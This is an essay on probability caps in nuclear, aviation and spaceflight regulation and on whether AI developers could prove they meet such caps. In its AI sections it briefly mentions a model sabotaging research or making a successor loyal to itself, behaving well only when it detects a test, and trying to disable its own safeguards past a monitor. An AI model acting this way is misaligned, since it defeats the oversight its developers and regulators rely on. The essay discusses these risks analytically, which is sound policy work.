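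The NRC gets more information from accidents that nearly happened. Since 1979, on the Lewis group's advice, it has collected incidents in which part of an accident sequence occurred and estimated how close each one came to core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC estimated a chance of about six in 1,000 that this would have led to core damage within a year. Such incidents can reveal a branch missing from the event tree long before a core melts.

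### One in a billion, and the 737 MAX

The binding US rule for airliners requires a catastrophic failure, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", but it doesn't set a numerical limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a figure of one in a billion per flight-hour in guidance, and a manufacturer may satisfy the rule in another way. A draft of that guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), describes its methods as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The final version, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers both qualitative and quantitative methods.

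Aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion limit from accident statistics. At the time, airliners had a serious accident about once in every million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

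Manufacturers can't confirm a failure rate this low by flying, because even with no failures they would need about three billion flight-hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log that many. Engineers rely on backup systems instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

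As in nuclear power, a design rule supplements the probability cap. Under the binding text, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the requirement by relying on one extremely reliable part.

Both the number and the design rule apply only to failures that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. For a "major" failure, which adds to the crew's work but is manageable, FAA guidance allows a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight-hour. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That rating allowed a failure rate 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic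 failure and allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same thing happened near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also set off several alarms, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

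In effect, Boeing had treated the pilots as a safety system that would almost never fail. The mistake was in the rating, which determined which limit applied, so better data on the sensors would not have corrected it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

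### Rockets and Martian soil

The FAA also licenses commercial space launches, for which the numerical risk limits are legally binding. Under the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public is at most 0.0001. The chance of harm to any one member of the public must also be no more than one in a million per launch.

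Suppose a rocket has a one in 20 chance of breaking up in flight, and the debris would then kill or seriously injure 0.001 people on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, which is half the limit. A fairly unreliable rocket can pass if it flies over empty ocean, so operators can meet the limit by keeping people out of the way as well as by building more reliable rockets.

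A one in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a one in a million chance of 100 casualties give the same expected number of casualties. The launch rule therefore separately requires operators to protect against large accidents in one of three ways. An operator can use a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course. It can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, which works like a cap on the size of harm. Or it can demonstrate that the rocket is reliable enough to satisfy the FAA.

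The overall limit covers debris, toxic releases and blast, and the FAA judges any other danger case by case. The operator's analysis must be statistically valid, and its results must be at least as cautious as past accidents and tests suggest. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any discrepancy before that vehicle flies again.

These checks matter because casualties would be a poor test of the limit. If 1,000 launches each carried the maximum risk, the expected total would be 0.1 casualties, so even a rule ten times too lax would probably go unnoticed for 500 launches. But rockets break up far more often than they hurt anyone, and every break-up gives engineers information about where debris falls.

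Martian soil might contain organisms that could spread on Earth, but nobody can say how likely that is or how much harm they would do. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group proposed that a mission bringing back Mars samples should have less than a one in a million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle at least 0.01 micrometres across, a size smaller than most viruses. The limit applies whether or not the particle is dangerous. No mission has yet returned a sample from Mars, so nobody has had to show that a real spacecraft meets the limit.

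### When the outcome is too rare to observe

A law is performance-based if it requires a result and leaves the method to the company. A probability cap is an extreme example. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that how well such laws work depends on whether the regulator can specify the result it wants and measure whether companies achieve it. An inspector can measure the smoke from a factory chimney, but even decades without an accident are weak evidence that a nuclear plant meets a probability cap. A plant with a one in 100 yearly chance of a disastrous accident, 100 times the NRC's core-damage benchmark, has a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one.

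The regulator therefore has to rely on predictions, and the company usually makes them. Companies can game official tests, as Volkswagen did when it programmed millions of diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. A regulator who suspects that a company has underestimated the probability of a rare disaster has no such independent measurement to check.

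*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report by a committee of the US National Academies, found the usual contrast between "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules too crude. It instead classified rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one cause of accidents or the danger as a whole. A pipeline rule might require a particular valve, or a pipe that withstands a certain pressure, and an inspector can check either. It might instead require the company to run a programme for finding and managing its own hazards, which takes a more skilled inspector to judge. A rule that simply penalised disastrous spills would be the hardest to use for prevention, because the regulator might see no spills for decades and so never learn which companies were careless.

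A cap on catastrophe sets a required result for the danger as a whole, so it has the same difficulty. Nuclear and aviation regulators reduce this difficulty by adding rules about single causes, such as the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. During the consultation on Part 53, one commenter objected to sorting accidents by their estimated frequency, on the grounds that very low frequencies can't be verified. The NRC kept the categories. In reply to another objection, it said that its assurance of safety comes from its standards as a whole, not from any single element.

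### What made the limits usable

Numerical limits have been most useful where engineers knew a system's parts and how they could fail, and a cap on AI would need the same knowledge or a substitute for it. Pumps, valves and flight computers have specified functions, so an analyst can list what happens when each one fails. The estimates were much weaker where people were part of the system. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards warned that the available methods mostly covered a plant's design and largely left out how well its staff ran it. The commissioners later agreed that good operation was vital to safety and that they could not quantify it in the same way.

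Engineers also had failure data, because parts fail far more often than whole systems. A generator that fails to start during a monthly test harms nobody, and the failure helps engineers estimate how often generators fail. Without such data, an event tree is still a good way to organise expert opinion, but multiplying several guesses can produce a very small number that looks more reliable than any of them.

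Past flight data are relevant to future flights because thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and an airline can expect tomorrow's flight to resemble today's. When the design changes, some of the old evidence stops applying. The 737 had been flying for about 50 years when the MAX entered service, but that record included no evidence of how pilots would respond to MCAS, its new flight-control software.

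Finally, society survived the nuclear and aviation accidents and could correct the limits. Three Mile Island led the NRC to adopt its safety goals, and the 737 MAX returned to service with software that compares two sensors. An organism from Mars that spread across the Earth might leave no chance to make such corrections. The European study group's criterion is workable because it concerns an earlier step, the failure of a container, which engineers can test repeatedly in a laboratory by dropping containers and breaking their seals.

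## Could an AI developer show that it was below a probability cap?

AI developers lack the decades of failure records that nuclear and aviation engineers have. People have still proposed numerical limits for AI developers, and two of these limits differ by a factor of more than ten million.

### 1% a month

The looser figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively suggested four options for US law. The numbers in the table are the paper's examples.

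| Option | What a company would have to do | What an auditor would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving its most capable models, including those it uses only internally | Whether the company is still training them |
| Compute shares | Spend at least 70% of its computing power on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research | How the company divides its computing power |
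| Delay | Automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models are doing the research |
| Risk limit | Keep existential risk below 1% per month | How likely the company is to cause an existential catastrophe |

Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap. They propose that the government start with the simplest option and work towards the risk limit, adopting either the compute shares or the delay along the way, but not both.

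A company would have to publish all the code and results from the share of its compute set aside for safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used this share to build more capable models would be giving its work to competitors. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares. The delay would slow the process by which AI systems speed up AI research, and postpone the day when a system could sabotage that research or make its successor loyal to itself.

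The pause, the compute shares and the delay are limits on conduct, and an auditor can check them without deciding how dangerous a model is. Lifland and colleagues regard them as imperfect proxies for lower risk. Their risk limit restricts risk directly, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk.

Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk limit would be ideal, because it would reward anything that made a company safer. For example, companies could agree to use safer algorithms that needed ten times as much computing power, and each would get credit for the lower risk. A company with a strong safety case could also build a better model and use it for safety research. But they consider the risk limit less robust than the other options if the government is malicious or incompetent, because risk assessment is subjective. An official who wanted to help one company could choose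 assessors known for low estimates. It would be harder to manipulate a count of computer chips in this way.

The example cap of 1% a month permits a great deal of risk. A company at the cap has a 99% chance of getting through each month without causing a catastrophe, so its chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 89%. Its risk is therefore about 11% over one year and 45% over five. Five companies at the cap would together reach 45% in a single year if their risks were independent. A government might still accept such a cap for a few months if it believed that the companies were already running a higher risk.

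### One in 100 million a year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, would allow far less risk. In December 2025, he gave pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he thought the human race would accept a risk of extinction "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", which he compared to the background risk from hazards such as asteroids. A company at the AI Futures Project's example limit would pose a risk about 11 million times Russell's figure.

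Russell also derived a figure from nuclear power in a 2025 press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He started from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year and reasoned that extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely. He concluded that today's AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a risk of about one in 1,000 per year.

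The result depends heavily on the starting point. The US benchmark for core damage in a reactor is one in 10,000 per year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's meltdown figure. Applying the same reasoning to that benchmark would give a limit for AI between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically worked out what risk the benefits would justify.

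When the lawyers asked Russell whether there was a reliable way to put a percentage on the risk he wants to limit, he called this "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how the systems work. The cap was still useful to him, because he could say that nothing the companies' chief executives had told the public suggested they were close to meeting it.

That argument depends on who has the burden of proof. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, Russell said developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it. He gave no probability and called "safe" too ill-defined to serve as a requirement for now. As a minimum, he asked for proof that a system would not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. If a law combined this burden of proof with a limit of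 one in 100 million, and no developer could prove compliance, the law would amount to a ban on the systems it covered.

### Using the number without obeying it

Koessler and colleagues agree with Lifland and colleagues that a limit on risk is the best kind of limit in theory, and that unreliable estimates are its main weakness. They argue that a capability threshold may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless and miss a dangerous one, while a limit on risk covers whatever might hurt people. A regulator can also apply the same risk limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons. If it set a separate capability threshold for each, it might accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

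A limit fixed in advance also stops a company from seeing a high estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. But the company may be tempted to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that estimating risk involves so much judgement that a company could get the result it wants and still look rigorous. They suggest splitting the question among several assessors. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much AI helps an attacker come up with the idea, and others could estimate how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the organism.

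Another difficulty is how to account for competitors' models. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an assessor asks how much risk each one adds to a world that already contains the other four. Each may seem to add very little, because an attacker who lost access to one model could use another. All five companies could then meet the cap, even though an attacker could do great damage with any of their models.

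For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would mainly use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds. The regulator would first choose an acceptable risk, perhaps a one in 10,000 yearly chance that AI enables a major biological attack. Analysts would then model how such an attack could happen and estimate how much help an AI system could give before the risk exceeded the limit. The company would test its systems for that level of ability and would have to add safeguards to any that reached it.

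A company whose risk estimate was above the limit might also have to tell its board or the regulator, or bring in outside evaluators. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given its risk estimates, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimates or if the capability is very valuable. This is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it restores some of the company's freedom to explain away high estimates, which the limit was supposed to remove.

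### Three million years without a catastrophe

The most direct evidence of safety would be a long record without a catastrophe. If a system's chance of causing one is *p* per year, its chance of running for *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below *p*, the developer needs a clean record of about 3/*p* years, because a system with risk *p* would have only about a 5% chance of running that long without a catastrophe.

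| Limit | Time without a catastrophe needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% per month | 25 years |
| One in a million per year | 3 million years |
| One in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

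Running a million copies of a model at once doesn't cut the time an AI company needs from three million years to three, because the cap applies to the whole system. With a million copies running, each may add only one in a trillion to the yearly risk, so the company collects evidence a million times faster but needs a million times as much. The copies also share the same faults and run in the same world, so a million copies running in peacetime won't reveal a fault that would show only during a war.

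Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the wait, including speeding up the tests. If a system handles one input a month, and engineers can test each response in a tenth of a second, the tests take 16 days. A developer could put an AI system through years of simulated decisions in a week. But the simulation would have to resemble the real world closely, and someone would have to recognise the bad decisions. If the model could detect the simulation, its good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

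A developer could also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. AI developers similarly test their models and train away the failures they find. The early failures are common and easy to find, but meeting a strict cap depends mostly on the rare ones that remain.

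The third way is to add backups. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, run once a second, and each make one mistake in a million runs. The group will give a wrong answer only about once in 100 million hours if their mistakes are independent, but could do so as often as once in 100 hours if their mistakes coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each one on a million inputs. The programs shared far more mistakes than they would have if the mistakes were independent.

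An AI developer might use one model to watch another for signs of dangerous behaviour, but both could fail at once, because models that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots. Testing can show that two safeguards often fail together, but it cannot establish that they almost never do. Butler and Finelli concluded that society had to accept lower reliability for life-critical software or give up proving its reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise called the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

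### The chance that the safety case is wrong

Since no developer can wait three million years, its safety case has to rest mostly on argument. It might say that the model lacks certain skills, that a monitor would catch it if it misbehaved, and that staff could then shut it down. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the probability at the end of such an argument holds only if the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

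P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10 million, a tenth of the model cap of one in a million. The regulator thinks the safety case has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a system with a flawed safety case has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the cap. Almost all the risk comes from this possibility, which the developer's estimate leaves out.

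The regulator could approve the system only if it believed that the chance of a serious flaw in the developer's argument was below about one in 1,100. Ord and colleagues give reasons to doubt that any long technical argument is that reliable. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

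Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation from mistakes in the model, such as leaving out something important, and mistakes in the underlying theory. An astronomer who estimates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth may get the arithmetic or the orbit wrong, but can rely on the theory of gravity. AI developers have no equally good theory of how a trained system will behave in new situations. A safety case might contain correct arithmetic and still rest on the false assumption that good behaviour in tests will continue after release.

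If a flawed argument puts the risk at one in 10 million, the true risk could be far higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate might just as well have made it too high as too low.

A developer can reduce the problem by presenting a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. In the example above, the total risk would fall to about one in 5 million, well within the cap. But the arguments probably won't be independent if the same staff wrote both or both rely on the same tests. If the second argument is flawed in one in five cases where the first is, the total risk is about two in a million, which is over the cap again.

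Flaws in a safety case matter much less under a loose cap. If a developer estimates the risk at 0.5% a month, a 1% chance of a flaw that would raise the risk to 10% brings the total only to about 0.6%, which still meets a limit of 1%. Flaws matter most when the claimed risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how courts should handle fears about scientific experiments, and mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, practically the only thing that matters is the chance of a mistake in the argument.

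Some people who worry about AI catastrophe expect companies to fail to show that their risk is below a cap. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* criticises others in the field for acting as though companies will make such cases for systems that threaten human existence, and as though companies would behave very differently if they couldn't.

### Why very low estimates are usually too low

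Even a regulator with honest assessors would have trouble, because a cap selects the projects with the lowest estimates. Suppose many developers apply for permission, and the yearly risks of their projects centre on one in 1,000, with about two-thirds between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The assessors are equally likely to guess too high or too low, and about two-thirds of their estimates are within a factor of 30 of the truth. An assessor then estimates one project's risk at one in a million, which is exactly the cap.

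On these assumptions, the project's expected risk is about 7.5 in 10,000, or 750 times the estimate. Very few projects have a risk as low as one in a million, while many have a risk of around one in 10,000, and assessors will sometimes underestimate such a risk by a factor of 100. A project with an extremely low estimate is therefore much more likely to be an ordinary project whose risk was underestimated than a project that is actually that safe.

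The calculation is easiest in powers of ten. The projects' true risks centre on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. If both follow bell curves, the estimate should get a weight of 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 0.31. An estimate of −6 is three below the centre, so the best guess for the true value is −3 − 0.31 × 3, or −3.92, which is a risk of one in 8,400. The expected risk is about six times that, because the true value could be well above or below the best guess, and the higher possibilities add much more to the average than the lower ones subtract.

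Better estimates would change the result greatly. The table compares these assessors with others whose estimates are typically accurate to within a factor of two (0.3 powers of ten).

| | Within a factor of 30 | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk of a project estimated at one in a million | 750 in a million | 2.2 in a million |
| Chance that the project is really below the cap | 0.6% | 19% |
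| Estimate needed to bring the expected risk down to the cap | One in 2 quadrillion | One in 2.4 million |

The regulator could correct the problem with the better assessors by demanding a somewhat lower estimate, but with the worse ones it would have to demand an estimate so low that no safety case could support it.

These results assume that a typical project has a risk of one in 1,000. If a typical project had a risk of one in a million instead, an estimate of one in a million from the worse assessors would imply an expected risk of about six in a million. To interpret an estimate for any one project, the regulator therefore needs some idea of how dangerous frontier projects usually are, which experts disagree about.

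The effect also gets stronger if companies can keep repeating the assessment. In the usual process that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company whose estimate is above the limit adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The new safeguards may well reduce the risk, but each attempt is also another chance for an assessor to miss something.

### How far apart the experts are

This disagreement became front-page news in September 2026, when the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reported this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about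 AI killing us all* but was more worried about people using AI to hurt each other.

Individual estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. Some estimates refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date.

Survey questions are more precise, and the answers are less extreme. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power by humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. That audience had chosen to attend, so the gap is partly due to who was asked, and the choice of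 members could skew a panel's estimate in the same way.

AI experts and skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38% (80,000 Hours, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024).

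The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a panel of experts about a less extreme disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's median estimates of the probability in two scenarios. If AI progress is slow, the estimates are 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, they are 1% and 10%. To compare these figures with a cap, one can convert them to average yearly risks.

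| Forecast | Total chance | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction within ten years | More than 10% | More than 1 in 100 |
| Panel, rapid progress: over 10% of people killed by 2100 | 10% | 1 in 700 |
| Panel, slow progress: over 10% of people killed by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |

Each of these averages is at least 50 times the model cap of one in a million per year. But the forecasts cover all AI systems together, while the cap applies to each system separately. If 50 systems contributed equally to the risk that the superforecasters estimated, each would be roughly at the cap. Russell's limit is 100 times stricter, so on any of these forecasts the average system would exceed it unless there were thousands of systems.

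The looser limit of 1% a month has the opposite problem. Even an estimate of 10% in ten years averages only about 0.09% a month, so most of the experts who warn about AI would let the companies pass in an average month. The limit would matter if the risk were concentrated in a short period. If half of that 10% fell in the three months after a company fully automated its research, the risk would be about 1.7% a month and the company would have to stop, but its assessors would need to recognise those three months in advance.

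Experts disagree partly about how AI will behave, and ordinary test results may not settle this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, describes one group of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. A regulator could exclude these experts from its panels, but this would probably raise the risk estimates, and companies could complain that the panels were biased against them.

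Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend as much on how it is defined as on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. It gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by then if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of risk as more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the examples of such outcomes included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

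Taking the median forecast of a large panel of experts would give the regulator a single number, but it would hide much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about AI progress generally, and found that roughly half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

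### Can better risk models help?

The best reply is that estimates can improve. Nuclear engineers once had little idea how likely a meltdown was, but learned a lot by breaking the accident into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. Analysts divide a danger such as cyberattacks into scenarios and model each one separately. Where data are missing, they use a form of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They then link the estimates to things they can measure, so that they can revise the risk estimate when a new AI system does better in tests.

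Suppose 40 criminal groups each attack five hospitals a year and succeed 10% of the time, which makes 20 successful attacks a year. If a new AI system raises their success rate to 15%, there will be 30. Analysts can compare every number in this calculation with police reports, insurance claims or experiments, and a year later they can check whether the prediction was accurate.

A model of human extinction would have to include steps that nobody has observed. Splitting the problem into steps still helps, because it shows where the experts disagree, but small errors in the steps can multiply into a large one. If a scenario has five steps and the experts' estimate for each is off by a factor of two, independent errors will partly cancel, and the final answer will typically be off by a factor of about five. If the experts are too optimistic about every step, the answer will be 32 times too low,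 which is about as large as the worse assessors' typical error. Discussion within a panel may correct a mistake that one expert makes, but not a mistaken belief that everyone shares.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this method to cyberattacks, where analysts have unusually good data. It still cautions against basing decisions directly on its numbers without further validation, partly because language models produced some of the estimates. For now, according to the paper, the method is likely to be more useful for deciding where to put defences and for finding gaps in existing tests.

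At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could base these on model capabilities or estimates of risk, so they were free to adopt numerical risk limits. Later that year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to be using capabilities. At the end of 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* still described the field as focused on "if-then" scenarios, in which a dangerous capability triggers safeguards.

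A developer could give much stronger evidence for the probability of a narrower event, such as a monitoring system failing to notice an AI model's attempt to disable its own safeguards. If the monitor caught all of 3,000 realistic attempts in a test, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind. To turn this into a yearly probability of catastrophe, someone would still have to estimate how often the model will make such attempts, how much they will differ from the tested ones, and how many of the missed attempts would lead to catastrophe.

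## Why would a law forbid conduct that is often harmless?

A regulator that reviews safety cases nobody can fully check will sometimes approve a dangerous system. A legislature that expects such mistakes may pass a prophylactic rule, which forbids the whole class of projects, including those that would have done no harm.

A famous example is the Miranda rule for American police. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. Until the 1960s, judges had to decide whether the police had forced each disputed confession, often with little evidence beyond the officer's word and the suspect's. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court added a simpler test. Before questioning a suspect in custody, officers must explain the right to stay silent and the right to a lawyer. If they don't, prosecutors can't use the answers to prove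 their main case. The rule therefore also excludes some confessions that nobody forced, because some suspects would have talked freely without a warning.

In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished breaking a rule from causing the harm it is meant to prevent. Carlos Vega, a sheriff's deputy in Los Angeles, questioned Terence Tekoh about a reported sexual assault at the medical centre where Tekoh worked, without giving him the *Miranda* warning. Tekoh wrote a statement, which prosecutors used at his trial. The jury acquitted him, and he sued Vega for violating his constitutional rights. The Court ruled against Tekoh because an officer can break the *Miranda* rules without compelling anyone to confess. It added that judges should apply a prophylactic rule they created only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Prosecutors may therefore use an unwarned statement, but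 not a forced one, to challenge a defendant who tells a different story in court. Three justices dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, they thought *Miranda* had given suspects a constitutional right, so Tekoh should have been able to sue.

*The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules* (Strauss 1988) argues that constitutional law is full of rules like the one in *Miranda*, which critics have treated as an oddity that judges invented without authority. For example, courts are suspicious of almost any law that restricts speech because of its content. Some of these laws would do no harm, but judges can't reliably tell when officials are trying to silence their opponents. In Strauss's view, a court choosing a legal test should allow for the mistakes that people will make when they apply it.

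Legislatures write prophylactic rules too, and they don't have to defend their authority to do so. Alcohol limits for drivers are a common example. American adults report well over 100 million drives a year after drinking too much, and crashes involving drunk drivers kill more than 10,000 people a year, so roughly one such drive in 10,000 ends in a death. A police officer can't tell which drives will be fatal, but a one-minute breath test lets the officer stop a drunk driver before anything happens. The model AI ban similarly prohibits systems that can train their own successors, even though having that ability doesn't in itself hurt anyone.

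### When a ban beats a review

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how often case-by-case review would go wrong. Suppose developers propose some projects that the ban would cover. A share *q* are dangerous, and each of these does harm *H* if it goes ahead. Each safe project brings a benefit *B*. A reviewer misses a share *m* of the dangerous projects and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the safe ones. Each review costs *A*.

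A ban that everyone obeys produces no harm and no benefit. Under a review, the average project brings a benefit of (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*, but it also brings an expected harm of *q* × *m* × *H* and the cost of the review. The ban is therefore better when

*q* × *m* × *H* + *A* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*

Suppose there are 100 projects, of which ten are dangerous, and each safe one has a benefit *B* of $1 billion. The reviewer wrongly blocks a fifth of the safe projects and approves the other 72, for a total benefit of $72 billion, and the reviews cost little enough to ignore. If the reviewer misses 30% of the dangerous projects, three get through, and a ban is better if each does more than $24 billion of harm, or 24 times *B*. If the reviewer misses only 1%, an average of 0.1 dangerous projects get through, and a ban is better only if each does more than $720 billion of harm, or 720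 times *B*.

The table shows how large *H* has to be for the ban to win, with *f* still at 0.2 and *A* at zero.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Reviewer misses 30% | Reviewer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 264 × *B* | 7,920 × *B* |
| 10% | 24 × *B* | 720 × *B* |
| 50% | 2.7 × *B* | 80 × *B* |

A reviewer who blocks too much also strengthens the case for a ban. If *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first example, the threshold falls from 24 times *B* to 12 times *B*, because the review now prevents most of the benefit it was supposed to preserve.

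A legislature could also do nothing. When a tenth of the projects are dangerous and the reviewer misses 30% of those, allowing everything is best if *H* is below about 2.6 times *B*, a review is best if *H* is between 2.6 and 24 times *B*, and a ban is best if *H* is higher. A better reviewer extends the range where review is best at both ends.

In a catastrophe, *H* can be enormous. If each dangerous project were certain to cause $100 trillion of harm, or 100,000 times *B*, review would be better than the ban only if the reviewer missed fewer than about one dangerous project in 14,000. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer was that good, someone would have to test the reviewer on about 42,000 realistic dangerous projects, and the reviewer would have to catch every one.

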